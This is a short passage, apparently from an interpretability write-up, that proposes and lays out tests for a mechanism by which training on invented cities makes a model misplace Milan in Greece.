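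In the Milan example, training on invented cities might raise a certain latent at the last token of "Milan". The higher activation would make later attention heads retrieve less about the city, and "Greece" would then become a more likely answer than "Italy". Each step can be tested. If this mechanism is right, preventing the latent from rising during training should prevent the error. Returning it to its normal value in the finished model should restore the attention as well as the answer. If the experimenter holds the attention at its damaged level, returning the latent to normal should no longer help. The experimenter should also be able to predict which other cities the model gets wrong before asking about them.
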